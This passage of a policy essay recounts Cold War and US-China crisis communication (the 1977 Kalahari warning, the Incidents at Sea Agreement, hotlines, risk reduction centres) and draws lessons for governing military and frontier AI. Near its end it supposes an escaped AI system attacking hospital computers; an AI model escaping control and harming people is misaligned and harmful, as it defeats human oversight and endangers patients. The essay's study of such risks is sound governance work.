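Both superpowers wanted to keep South Africa from getting the bomb, which fits the theory that they colluded against new nuclear states better than the events of 1963 or 1969 do. But their other aims differed. Moscow could embarrass the West by publicising Western links with the apartheid government. Washington wanted to stop a test without losing South Africa's help elsewhere in the region. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1977–1980, Volume XVI* describes South Africa as an important partner in the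 independence negotiations in southern Africa. The shared interest in preventing a test was enough for the two governments to exchange messages for a few weeks, but not for them to agree on what South Africa should do next.

Moscow had found the site but had almost no influence over South Africa. The United States and France could threaten to withhold nuclear fuel and equipment, so they were the right governments to warn. Their influence was limited, though, and they would lose much of it if they carried out the threat. Andrew Young, quoted by The Press (1977), argued that autumn that "to cut things off now" would encourage South Africa to develop its nuclear potential separately, while continued contact might persuade it to accept safeguards.

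Publicity probably also added to the pressure. White House officials told The New York Times they were impressed that Brezhnev had written privately instead of publicly denouncing South Africa and its Western suppliers, but TASS issued such a denunciation two days later, and Christopher's draft reply objected to it. The public charge and the approaching conference in Lagos gave American officials a reason to hurry, and they planned to use the conference to put pressure on South Africa. The private message gave Washington time to prepare, but it is far from clear that it would have produced even the assurances without the publicity.

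A warning about a dangerous AI project in a third country would be most useful if it gave the location of a data centre and went to a government that supplied the centre's chips. A warning that someone had copied a model, or that a model had acquired a dangerous ability, would be much harder to check from outside, so the recipient would have to decide how far to trust its rival.

Governments can also use what sounds like a warning to make a threat or test a reaction, as Davydov may have done. Brezhnev told Carter what a third country was doing and asked him to help stop it, whereas Davydov described what his own government might do and asked how the United States would respond. If a Chinese intelligence officer asked an American how the United States would react if another country's AI laboratory were sabotaged, the Americans would need to find out whether China was preparing such an attack.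 They would also need to give a clear answer, so that China did not take silence or vagueness as permission.

### The cases that become public

These three cases can't show how often quiet warnings succeed. Most of the evidence comes from American files, and the National Security Archive published much of it. Soviet records might show what Davydov's instructions were, or why TASS published the Kalahari charge so soon after Brezhnev's private message. The South African cables contain denials that later proved false.

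Officials also decide which American documents become public. When the State Department published Seaborg's diary entry in its official history, it left out the remark about an accidental drop. The remark became available only after the Department of Energy reviewed the document again. Censors have removed details of American intelligence from several of the 1977 papers. According to Pierce, major Carter Library files on South Africa's nuclear programme remain closed. The State Department's *South Africa*, a list of documents from 1977 and 1978, includes a one-page memorandum from the CIA director that is still entirely secret.

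There were probably other quiet warnings. Christopher's draft reply reminded Brezhnev that the United States had raised sensitive questions about proliferation with the Soviet Union before without commenting publicly. White House officials told The New York Times that the two governments had been cooperating closely against the spread of nuclear weapons for almost three years. If any of those exchanges stopped a programme early, both sides would have had good reason to keep it secret, so the known cases may make warnings look less effective than they were. But ignored warnings might also have left few records.

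Governments may also decide not to send a warning. A month after the Vela satellite recorded its flash, an American discussion paper addressed whether to inform the Soviet Union. By then the United States had reason to suspect that South Africa had broken the promise Christopher had passed on to Dobrynin, and telling Moscow would have meant admitting that the promise might have been worthless.

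## Rules for dangerous encounters at sea

Captains of warships about to collide may have only a minute to decide what to do, while governments warned about a nuclear test site have days. During the 1960s, American and Soviet crews often ran the risk of collision on purpose. They flew low over each other's ships, shone searchlights onto bridges, aimed weapons in mock attacks and bumped hulls. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes how a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the American carrier Essex in May 1968, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on the bomber. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with an American destroyer that was keeping them away from another carrier.

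The historian David Winkler, cited in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, blamed the encounters on the growth of the Soviet navy after the Cuban missile crisis and the war in Vietnam, which brought the two fleets closer together. The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, but Moscow did not accept until November 1970. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, think fear of escalation was probably the main reason it did. A Soviet exercise in 1970 involved more than 200 vessels and showed how easily large parts of both fleets could end up close together. A Soviet interpreter privately told the Americans that his admirals doubted whether some young captains had the maturity and skill to handle such encounters. Soviet spy ships had also begun to patrol off American coasts, where they were as exposed to harassment as American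 ones were near the Soviet Union.

### What the two navies agreed

US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It required captains to follow the international rules for preventing collisions, stay well clear of the other side's ships and not hinder them while they launched aircraft or refuelled. It banned mock attacks, aerobatics over ships, and shining lights onto a ship's bridge. Each side would normally give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft, such as a missile test. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to cover merchant ships.

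Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between the two sides' ships and aircraft. The Americans refused, and the agreement requires only that a ship watching another stay far enough away to avoid the risk of collision. Pedrozo approves, because he thinks a rival could use fixed distances to push surveillance away altogether.

In 1974 the two navies added a code of signals for manoeuvres that the international code did not cover. A captain who knew what the other ship was about to do had less reason to fear an attack. According to the U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), the signal "RT9" followed by a 6 means that a ship will cross astern of the other at 600 metres, and "ZL3" means that a captain has received a signal but not understood it.

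After an incident, the American navy can raise it directly with the Russian naval attaché in Washington. Under the navy's instructions, these exchanges "are not diplomatic protests". American crews must send a detailed report within 15 working days, with a chronology, charts and preferably video, even when the Russians accuse the Americans. Such evidence reveals very little, because the Russian crew already knows that an American ship was there. A spy service that wants to accuse a rival of stealing an AI model can rarely show its evidence so freely.

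Intelligence services did not run the negotiations. Warner led the American negotiators, and Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits naval staffs with settling the text in two nine-day sessions. After the first session, the White House planned to ask the CIA, the State and Defense Departments and the Joint Chiefs of Staff to review the draft. In a memorandum to Kissinger, *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, Sonnenfeldt (1971) wanted the review to ensure that the American position protected intelligence interests. The agreement protected them by treating surveillance as a normal activity and making it safer.

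### Why the yearly review survived

The agreement also required delegations from the two navies to meet every year. Before the first review, in 1973, Vice Admiral John Weinel told the American delegates to show no interest in secrets, because "we are not on any intelligence missions". Winkler (2016) recounts in *Trust Began with a Lie* that an airline then lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. Weinel joked to his counterpart, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev took it well and praised Weinel's honesty around Washington.

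The review faced a harder test in 1980, months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly harassing the USS Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea, and the head of the American navy considered postponing that May's meeting. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponing because Moscow might claim that Washington had broken the agreement and demand a new negotiation. He also argued that the review was the proper place to complain about the Harlan County. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish outings. Their hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

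Low rank and low publicity helped keep the meetings going. Admirals could meet without suggesting that relations were back to normal, and Washington could show its displeasure by cutting back the programme instead of cancelling the meeting. According to April 1981 memoranda in the Reagan Library's *Navy* file, Washington had halved the previous year's meeting to five days and dropped the usual goodwill tour, and planned to do the same again. One official who had attended a review said the Soviets valued the talks more than the Americans did, as "a membership badge in the superpower navy club". The Soviet navy also had its own reason to continue, because no other Soviet service had such a relationship with an American counterpart.

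But Cifrino's first argument relied on the agreement being formal. Because the two governments had promised to meet every year, officials who wanted to skip a meeting had to explain why skipping it would not be a breach. An unwritten understanding would have given him much less basis for that argument.

### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. He takes the figures from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and doesn't explain what counted as an incident or which years the higher figure covers. Bogart writes in *Incidents at Sea* that Winkler's book on the subject lists some 250 adversarial encounters. At 100 incidents a year, it would take less than three years to reach that total, so the two counts must use very different definitions.

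The timing is a bigger problem. Redden and Saunders report that even without an agreement, incidents dropped markedly in late 1968 and stayed low through 1969, partly because American officials had complained. They rose again in 1970. If the figure of 100 comes from a bad year, some of the later fall might have happened anyway. Relations between the two governments were also improving in 1972, which may have made captains more careful.

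The agreement's record in periods of tension is better evidence. During the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Soviet navy harassed American and Japanese ships trying to recover the wreckage. The United States protested by the agreed method, and the American fleet commander recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out", which they did. That year the navy secretary, John Lehman, said Soviet crews had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them at reviews, and American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers. In 1985, long after détente ended, he said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

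These witnesses were praising an arrangement they helped to run, and nobody seems to have published a year-by-year count. Still, they describe specific changes by both sides. The lull of 1968 and 1969 was closer to tacit coordination, and it ended when the Soviet navy held a large exercise. After 1972 the navies could complain about a breach and repair the damage. The agreement probably helped sustain the decline more than it helped start it.

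The agreement did not end hostility between the navies. The Chinese historian Zhang argues in *Beyond Competition* that it "merely changed the form of confrontation". Some dangerous maneuvers also continued. In 2016 Russian aircraft buzzed an American destroyer, and shortly afterward a Russian fighter rolled over an American reconnaissance plane. Winkler called these rare hiccups in a 44-year-old accord.

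### When the two sides disagreed on the law

On 12 February 1988, two Soviet frigates deliberately rammed the American warships Caron and Yorktown off Crimea. The American ships were in the Soviet territorial sea, the belt of coastal water that a state controls. The Soviet Union required foreign warships to get permission before entering it. The United States had sent the two ships to assert a right of innocent passage, which it held allowed warships to cross without permission if they did nothing hostile.

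Rules of safe seamanship could not settle this dispute, because the Soviet captains were using collisions to enforce a legal claim. The 1972 agreement also applied only beyond the territorial sea. The two governments settled it by negotiating about the law. In September 1989, at Jackson Hole in Wyoming, they declared that all warships have the right of innocent passage without giving notice or asking permission. The Soviet Union had changed its position, perhaps because its navy now sailed the world and wanted the same freedom.

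That June, the two militaries had also signed an agreement on dangerous activities over land and in territorial waters, modelled on the 1972 one. One provision forbade hazardous interference with the other side's command and control networks. So American and Soviet generals could agree to limit some electronic interference, at least once relations had improved.

### China and the United States

In January 1998 the United States and China signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the American delegation kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because the phrase recalled the Cold War. The negotiators borrowed many provisions of the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement, including the yearly meeting, but left out its system of signals. Redden and Saunders also find the 1998 agreement vaguer than the 1972 one. American officers wanted to use the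 meetings to work out procedures for ships and aircraft, while Chinese officers wanted to discuss broader political and military questions.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, and China held its crew for 11 days. Beijing at first didn't answer American calls, and the two sides didn't hold a special meeting under the 1998 agreement until September. Contacts between the militaries stopped for more than a year, whereas the American and Soviet navies had kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

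The plane was flying over China's exclusive economic zone, the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast, where it controls fishing and mining. The United States says any country may gather intelligence in and above such waters, but China regards doing so as a hostile act.

Redden and Saunders argue that the existing rules were good enough to prevent collisions, and that China sometimes broke them on purpose. It harassed American ships and aircraft to make surveillance riskier, hoping that Washington would do less of it. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. One Chinese officer told American counterparts that China valued its people's safety but put national security first. A rule that made the encounters safe would have taken away China's leverage. The Soviet Union had less to gain from danger in 1972, since its own spy ships needed protection and a collision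 might have led to nuclear war.

The 1998 agreement also left out many of the ships that caused trouble. In March 2009, two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag the cable that the American surveillance ship Impeccable was towing, then forced it to halt by stopping in front of it. Three Chinese government vessels, only one of them from the navy, were directing the cargo ships. Pedrozo points out that an agreement between navies would not bind fishing boats, cargo ships or coastal patrols. He also says that Chinese military pilots had meanwhile become more careful around American planes. If he is right, the reason may have been their colleague's death more than the agreement.

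Pedrozo opposed copying the 1972 agreement partly because it would give a much weaker Chinese navy undue status. That argument is less persuasive now that China has more warships than the United States. Redden and Saunders thought in 2012 that China might become more willing to accept restraint over the next 10 to 15 years, as its ships sailed further from home. But Chinese admirals may value surveillance of foreign coasts and still want American ships kept away from China's.

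In 2014 the two defence ministries signed a non-binding memorandum on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, which called for a yearly assessment of incidents under the 1998 agreement. Incidents continued, and after a near-collision involving the American destroyer Decatur in 2018, Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* suggested replacing such voluntary understandings with a binding agreement. A binding agreement would probably not be enough, because the international collision rules already bind both countries. The article also suggested using the yearly assessment to discuss disputed legal terms, which is closer to what worked at Jackson Hole.

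### Ships and aircraft without crews

*AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the American think tank CNAS, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled partly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would cover military drones that choose some of their own actions, mainly at sea and in the air. A human captain can follow an order such as "defend our claims, but don't start a war", whereas a drone follows its programming even when circumstances have changed. A rival that sees a drone turn towards a warship also can't tell whether anyone intended the move.

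The idea has attracted some support. Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, cited the 1972 agreement in 2020 when he called for measures to build confidence between the two militaries, including on AI. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to study the proposal and a later expert workshop. One participant guessed that more hours went into such measures that day than in all the time before. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raised the idea again in 2026. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) notes that militaries have little experience with uncrewed craft. Soviet admirals had a similar worry about their young captains.

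Rules about distance should transfer fairly well to drones. A warship's radar can measure how close a drone comes, whether a person or software is steering it. As Horowitz and Scharre put it, a drone's outward behaviour is visible "even if its code is not". However, "well clear" relies on a person's judgement, and a programmer has to turn it into numbers. The United States refused to agree on numbers in the first round of talks, in October 1971. Each navy could set its own safety margin privately, but then neither would know exactly when the other's drone would turn away.

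The reporting system should also work for drones, since video and radar tracks would still show what happened, but it would be harder to find out why. A navy could blame a software fault for a deliberate approach, and its rival could not check without seeing the code. Promises of better conduct would also be less informative. An admiral who orders captains to stop a practice can expect most of them to comply, and their behaviour over the years shows whether they have. A software update could correct a whole fleet of drones overnight, but the next update could undo the correction, so a drone's past good behaviour would be weak evidence of how it will behave in future.

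Marking autonomous craft is less promising. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that paint, lights or radio signals could show how much a craft decides for itself. But nothing forces owners to mark their craft truthfully, and a navy might label a remotely controlled boat as autonomous to blame the machine for an aggressive move. Honest markings could also mislead, because a craft may switch between modes, and even operators have misunderstood what their own systems were doing. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal others trust but misread could be more dangerous than no signal.

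They also propose keeping autonomous craft out of some areas. Breaches would be easy to see if the craft were recognisable, but governments would find it hardest to agree to keep them out of the disputed waters where encounters are most dangerous. Any of these rules could also break down if obeying it put a country at too great a disadvantage. Before the First World War, the law of naval warfare restricted attacks on merchant ships, but submarines could comply only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack. During the war, they soon began sinking merchant ships without warning.

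The 1972 agreement covers submarines only on the surface, where other ships can see them. Underwater, each navy tried to follow the other's submarines without being noticed, and neither wanted to discuss how. American and Russian submarines collided in 1992 and again in 1993. An AI system that breaks into hospital computers is more like a submerged submarine than a drone ship, because it has no visible course or distance that the other side can measure. Civilian AI incident reporting may help explain such a break-in, but a rule about conduct is of little use if neither side can see who broke it.

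## Hotlines and how they were used

A government that cannot see what a rival's machine has done can still ask the rival. Messages between governments were slow during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took more than eight hours to get from the American embassy in Moscow to Washington, and two days later he broadcast his answer on the radio to save time. A hotline, a standing and acknowledged link between governments for use in a crisis, would have been much faster. Schelling and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, had proposed one to American officials in 1958, and each government had put forward a plan by June 1962. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, write that the talks then stalled until the missile crisis showed the need. The two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963 and opened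 the line on 30 August.

### A teleprinter in the Pentagon

The Washington-Moscow hotline carried only text, which operators typed on teleprinters, and the famous red telephone never existed. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013), four American machines went to Moscow and four East German ones came to Washington, and the cable between them ran 10,000 miles through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language, which, according to Crypto Museum, was meant to avoid mistranslation and allow a little more time for thought.

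Officials had first considered a telephone. Simon and Simon write that the officials chose text because a leader on the telephone might lose his temper, phrase something badly or decide too quickly. Another reason, according to the historian Bernd Greiner in DW's *Ukraine war*, was that outsiders could not listen in. A cable can be tapped, but the two sides encrypted their messages with key tapes that their embassies delivered by hand.

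At the Pentagon, teams worked eight-hour shifts. A non-commissioned officer looked after the equipment, and an officer fluent in Russian translated. The teams tested the line every hour, which confirmed that it worked but could not show whether it would help in a crisis. The first American test message was a sentence about a quick brown fox, chosen because it uses every letter of the alphabet, and the Soviet operators answered with a poetic description of the sun setting over Moscow. According to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, the leaders themselves used the line only for New Year's greetings until June 1967.

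### Twenty messages in six days

Israel went to war with Egypt, a Soviet ally, on 5 June 1967. At 7:47 that morning, Washington time, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first serious message over the hotline. It reached the Pentagon at 7:59, and President Lyndon Johnson had a translation at 8:15, according to documents in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. Kosygin wanted to know whether Johnson was standing by the machine. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, telephoned Johnson with this question. Johnson asked what the Russians would want to do next, and McNamara said he didn't know.

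The two sides also had no settled etiquette for the hotline. American operators asked their Moscow counterparts how to address Kosygin, and Johnson's first message accordingly went to "Comrade Kosygin". Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, recalled in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* that the Russians wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them.

Kosygin's opening message urged both powers to help stop the fighting. Simon and Simon point out that nothing in it was too urgent to send through an embassy, which would have taken a few hours longer. The message mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan were already fighting, so they suspect that Soviet leaders had drafted it before the war, perhaps to gain time. They concede that Moscow may not have known that Syria and Jordan had joined.

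On 6 June Kosygin asked for a ceasefire and an Israeli withdrawal. Johnson replied at 10:21 a.m., backing a resolution that included both. Kosygin took nearly eight hours to answer. By then the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, Nikolai Fedorenko, had accepted a ceasefire without a withdrawal. Thompson thought the Americans would probably have agreed to withdrawal too, and concluded that the Russians "suffered from a communications problem". Fedorenko's instructions did allow a simple ceasefire as a fallback, so poor communication may not fully explain his decision. But Kosygin may have lost a concession he wanted because the hotline was faster than Moscow's contact with its own diplomats in New York.

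The same reply produced the clearest change in Soviet conduct. In his *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Johnson objected to Soviet reports that the United States had joined the attack, and to an Egyptian claim that American carrier aircraft had taken part. Soviet ships were following the carriers, and Johnson reminded Kosygin that "you know where our carriers are". Simon and Simon found that Moscow then checked with its ships, which confirmed Johnson's account, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet media. American diplomats had made the same complaint through ordinary channels with little effect. But Kosygin never told Johnson what the ships had reported, so American officials kept rebutting the charge.

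American officials most praised the exchange of 8 June, after Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the American surveillance ship Liberty near the Egyptian coast. The United States sent carrier planes towards the ship, which Soviet observers might have taken as a sign that it was entering the war. At 11:17 a.m. Johnson told Kosygin that Israel had apparently attacked in error and that the planes were only investigating. Just over an hour later, Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to the Egyptian president. Thompson called it a very successful use of the line. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told senators the next day that the government had used it "for the purpose for which it was invented", according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*.

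The timings make the episode less impressive. A State Department official had telephoned the Soviet embassy at 10:15 to explain the planes, an hour before Johnson's message. The commander of the American fleet had recalled the planes at 10:40, so Johnson was explaining a flight that had already turned back. He also didn't mention that the pilots had been allowed to destroy any attackers. Rusk told the senators that the Americans had suspected Egypt when they sent the message, but the message itself names Israel. The exchange probably increased trust, but nothing in the American record shows that Moscow had been about to mistake the planes for an attack.

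### The ultimatum of 10 June

At 8:48 a.m. on 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced in Syria, Kosygin wrote that the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions", including military ones, unless Israel stopped within hours. Thompson checked the Russian original to make sure the word "military" was there, which he could not have done with an interpreter on a telephone.

Johnson answered 51 minutes after Kosygin sent the ultimatum. He made no threat, and wrote that Israel had promised to stop and believed the firing had ended. Meanwhile he approved McNamara's proposal to turn the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Harold Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record* notes that Richard Helms, the CIA director, said Soviet submarines would report the turn to Moscow immediately. The turn therefore sent a much tougher message than Johnson's polite written reply. It was also closer to tacit bargaining,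 since Moscow had to infer its meaning.

Kosygin replied within minutes that Johnson's information was wrong and Israel was moving on Damascus. Helms tried to check this through friendly governments with embassies there. The two leaders could not settle the question over the hotline, because each was repeating what his own side or its ally had told him. Johnson's advisers were finally reassured that Israel had accepted a ceasefire by news from the Security Council, which they followed on television. Johnson sent the last of the 20 messages at 11:58.

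Johnson later told Kosygin that the line had helped ease the situation. Simon and Simon support this only in part. They note that nobody used it in the three weeks before the war, when it might have done most good, and they credit the peaceful outcome on 10 June mainly to the calm American reply. They also found that Boris Sedov, the KGB officer who later dealt with Kissinger, had orders to ask an American official that day how Washington would react to Soviet intervention. The two men met for lunch too late to affect events, since an intelligence channel that depends on meeting in person is too slow for a crisis that lasts three hours.

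There is some evidence that the messages also affected Israel. At 10 a.m. Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, told the Israeli ambassador that Washington had passed Israel's assurance of a ceasefire to the Russians. He said it had better be correct, "or our credibility with the Russians would suffer". Washington had been pressing Israel since the night before, and Israel had already taken the high ground it wanted, so the hotline doesn't deserve much of the credit. But it gave American officials another reason to press.

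### From emergency calls to routine notices

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They had to do the same for unidentified objects on missile-warning screens and signs of interference with warning systems, if these could create the same risk. Each side also agreed to announce missile tests that flew beyond its territory towards the other, and to use the hotline for anything urgent.

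This formal agreement is probably the closest precedent for reporting AI incidents, because it required a government to admit its own failures. But each government decided for itself which events were dangerous enough to report. The false satellite alarm of September 1983 was an obvious one to report, but no public record shows that Moscow told Washington about it, and it became widely known only in the 1990s.

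In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. Lawfare warns against confusing the link between them with the leaders' hotline. The centres' staff work around the clock, mostly exchanging the forms that treaties require on missile launches, inspections and weapons data. The New START treaty of 2010 alone produced more than 25,000 such notices. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, write that the American centre has both civilian and military staff, with a State Department official as director and a serving officer as deputy.

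Sending a routine notice doesn't require a president to decide that there is a crisis, and it gives operators constant practice. Routine use also makes the link's success hard to measure. Thousands of notices show that the centres function, but no one can count the missile tests that would have caused alarm without notice. A notice has to reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia about a scientific rocket before launching it in January 1995, but the message did not reach Russian radar crews, who reported a possible attack.

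### The warning of October 2016

In a non-binding joint statement in June 2013, Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended this system to cyber incidents. The risk reduction centres would carry urgent questions about hacking that seemed to come from the other country. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical data, and a secure phone line would connect a White House official with an official at Russia's security council.

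The best-known use came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, when the Obama administration warned Russia through the centres about hacking aimed at state election systems. According to NBC Philadelphia, the message said that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace and that "We will hold Russia to those standards." An American official quoted by Lawfare said that "the fact that we used this channel was part of the messaging". Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the channel was an ordinary line for telephone calls between heads of state, a claim VOA rated false. His answer still shows a weakness in the American approach, because using a special channel adds weight to a message only if the recipient also considers the channel special.

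Russia's reply was "noncommittal", according to CyberScoop. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that the activity "seemed to have curtailed". But the administration had already publicly blamed Russia on 7 October, so the effects of the two warnings are hard to separate. Russian hackers may also have finished what they intended to do. The message came too late to prevent the theft of Democratic Party emails, which WikiLeaks went on publishing until the eve of the vote. It may have discouraged interference with the voting itself, but nobody outside the Russian government knows whether Moscow had planned any.

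### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States has signed two hotline agreements with China. The first connects the presidents and dates to 1997, according to Pacific Forum (2022). A later one connects the defence ministries. Karson and Koh report that calls on the presidential line went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after the 2001 air collision near Hainan. A former Pentagon adviser told The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, that during the confrontation over the Impeccable in March 2009, "No one answered. It just rang." It took about 24 hours for military officials to talk. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, described a hotline that had "just rung in an empty room for hours upon hours", according to the South China Morning Post's *China watches for changes to US’ Taiwan policy after Kurt Campbell’s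 comments*.

Karson and Koh write that the defence line requires 48 hours' notice for a call. The Standard describes this as the time the other side has to respond, and adds that nothing stops senior officials from talking at once. Two willing governments could therefore ignore the delay. China left the line unused when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. In February 2023, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin called about the downed Chinese balloon and got no answer.

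One explanation for China's silence on hotlines is that it is a political signal. Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that the Chinese are wary of normalizing what they see as American provocations. Fortune (2023) reports a related suspicion that Washington uses hotlines to avoid the consequences of its actions. Carnegie Endowment (2021) finds that China also suspended channels during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996, which suggests that cutting off communication is a policy.

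The other explanation is that the officers who could answer the telephone don't have permission to speak. Fortune describes a system in which political leaders consult slowly and generals cannot talk to foreigners on their own authority. An officer who answered might have nothing to say, and saying the wrong thing could end his career.

Both explanations are probably true, at different stages of a crisis. A lack of authority could explain the day's delay in 2009, but it can't easily explain why Jiang Zemin, the Chinese president, took a week to accept President Bill Clinton's call after the Belgrade bombing. In 2023 China's defence ministry said openly that it had refused Austin's call because the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks. Collective leadership doesn't have to cause long silences either. The Soviet Politburo also made decisions as a group, but it stayed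 in session throughout the 1967 war, and on 10 June Kosygin could answer Johnson almost immediately.

If the problem is authority, the two governments could solve much of it in advance by giving duty officers standing permission to acknowledge a message and answer technical questions, without negotiating or accepting blame. The governments could also use text instead of voice, so that Chinese leaders could agree on an answer before anyone had to give it. These changes matter for the planned AI incident line, which *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) discusses. It took 24 hours to get an answer in 2009, and an AI system could do a great deal of harm in that time.

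More staff would not help if Beijing is leaving calls unanswered to send a message. Karson and Koh suggest limiting an AI channel to shared dangers such as malfunctions and theft by criminals, having civilian agencies run it, and using it regularly between emergencies. Beijing would then have less reason to treat answering as a concession, but it could still suspend the channel after a quarrel over Taiwan, as it has suspended other channels.

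A written notice can also be useful even if nobody replies. If Beijing sent the network addresses from which its escaped AI system was attacking American hospitals, defenders could block them without waiting for the two countries' leaders to talk. Washington would learn little if it asked first and heard nothing, because Chinese officials might be hiding an attack, protesting about something else or still waiting for permission to answer.

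## Statistical studies and experiments on secret signals

A government that gets a private answer from its rival still has to decide whether to believe it. Among the cases so far, the Kennedys trusted false private Soviet assurances about Cuba, and Putin dismissed an accurate American warning about terrorists. Researchers have looked for more general evidence in large document collections, surveys and simulated crises.

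Many theorists have expected private threats to have little influence. A leader who publicly threatens a rival and then backs down loses support at home. Political scientists call this loss an audience cost, and it gives the leader a reason to carry out the threat. Voters never hear a private threat, so a leader who is bluffing can make one almost as easily as a leader who is serious.

### What changed minds in the White House

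In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) tested this idea on the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the United States, Britain and France six months to withdraw their troops from West Berlin. He let the deadline pass but renewed the demand in 1961, and American officials had to keep guessing how far he would go.

Katagiri and Min digitised more than 18,000 declassified documents. These record private statements, public statements and the White House's evaluations of Soviet resolve, meaning Soviet leaders' willingness to fight rather than give way. They then used statistical learning, in which a computer finds patterns in more text than a person could compare by hand, to estimate how much each kind of signal affected those evaluations.

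Actions had the largest effect, followed by private statements and then public ones. Katagiri and Min argue that officials receive far more information than they can absorb, and that private messages are more precise. A speech by Khrushchev might be meant for East Germans, the Chinese or his own party as well as for Washington, but a remark to the American ambassador had one obvious audience.

The officials wrote their evaluations before they knew how the crisis would end, which makes the evaluations better evidence than memoirs. But an adviser who wanted more troops in Germany had a reason to overstate the danger on paper. And if Soviet leaders saved their most serious messages for private meetings, the content of those messages may explain part of the effect that the study attributes to privacy.

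The study also measures whether a message changed American minds, which a false message can do as well as a true one. Khrushchev's false assurances about Cuba, for example, would count as influential. Because the study covers only one crisis and one recipient, its results may not apply to Beijing and Washington, which have less practice in reading each other.

Discussing the talks between Trump and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, Min later argued that negotiations that start at the top are less likely to stay truly private and more likely to turn into public posturing. His argument would favour a meeting of intelligence officers over a summit, although a comparison of public and private statements doesn't test it.

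### Why a doubtful threat can still work

In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) accepts that private threats are less credible but argues that they can still work. Most earlier models gave only the threatening leader a domestic audience. In Kurizaki's game, the leader who receives the threat has one too, and giving in quietly hurts that leader less than giving in publicly.

Suppose a government facing a threat can either give up something worth 4 or refuse. If it refuses, it loses 10 in a war if the threat is real and nothing if the threat is a bluff. If it thinks the threat is real with probability p, its expected loss from refusing is 10p. It loses 4 by yielding to a private threat, so it yields if p is above 0.4. Yielding to a public threat adds a loss of, say, 3 from humiliation at home, so it yields only if p is above 0.7. A private threat will therefore succeed if the government thinks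 it 50% likely to be real, while a public threat will fail even at 60%. These numbers are invented, and in a full model p would itself depend on how often each kind of leader bluffs.

Kurizaki expects public threats to be more believable than private ones, but Katagiri and Min find in their Berlin study that private statements did more to change American estimates of Soviet resolve. Their study measures changes in belief, while Kurizaki explains when a government gives way, which depends on both what it believes and what it would lose by yielding. If the Berlin result holds more widely, private threats are both more believable and less damaging to yield to than public ones.

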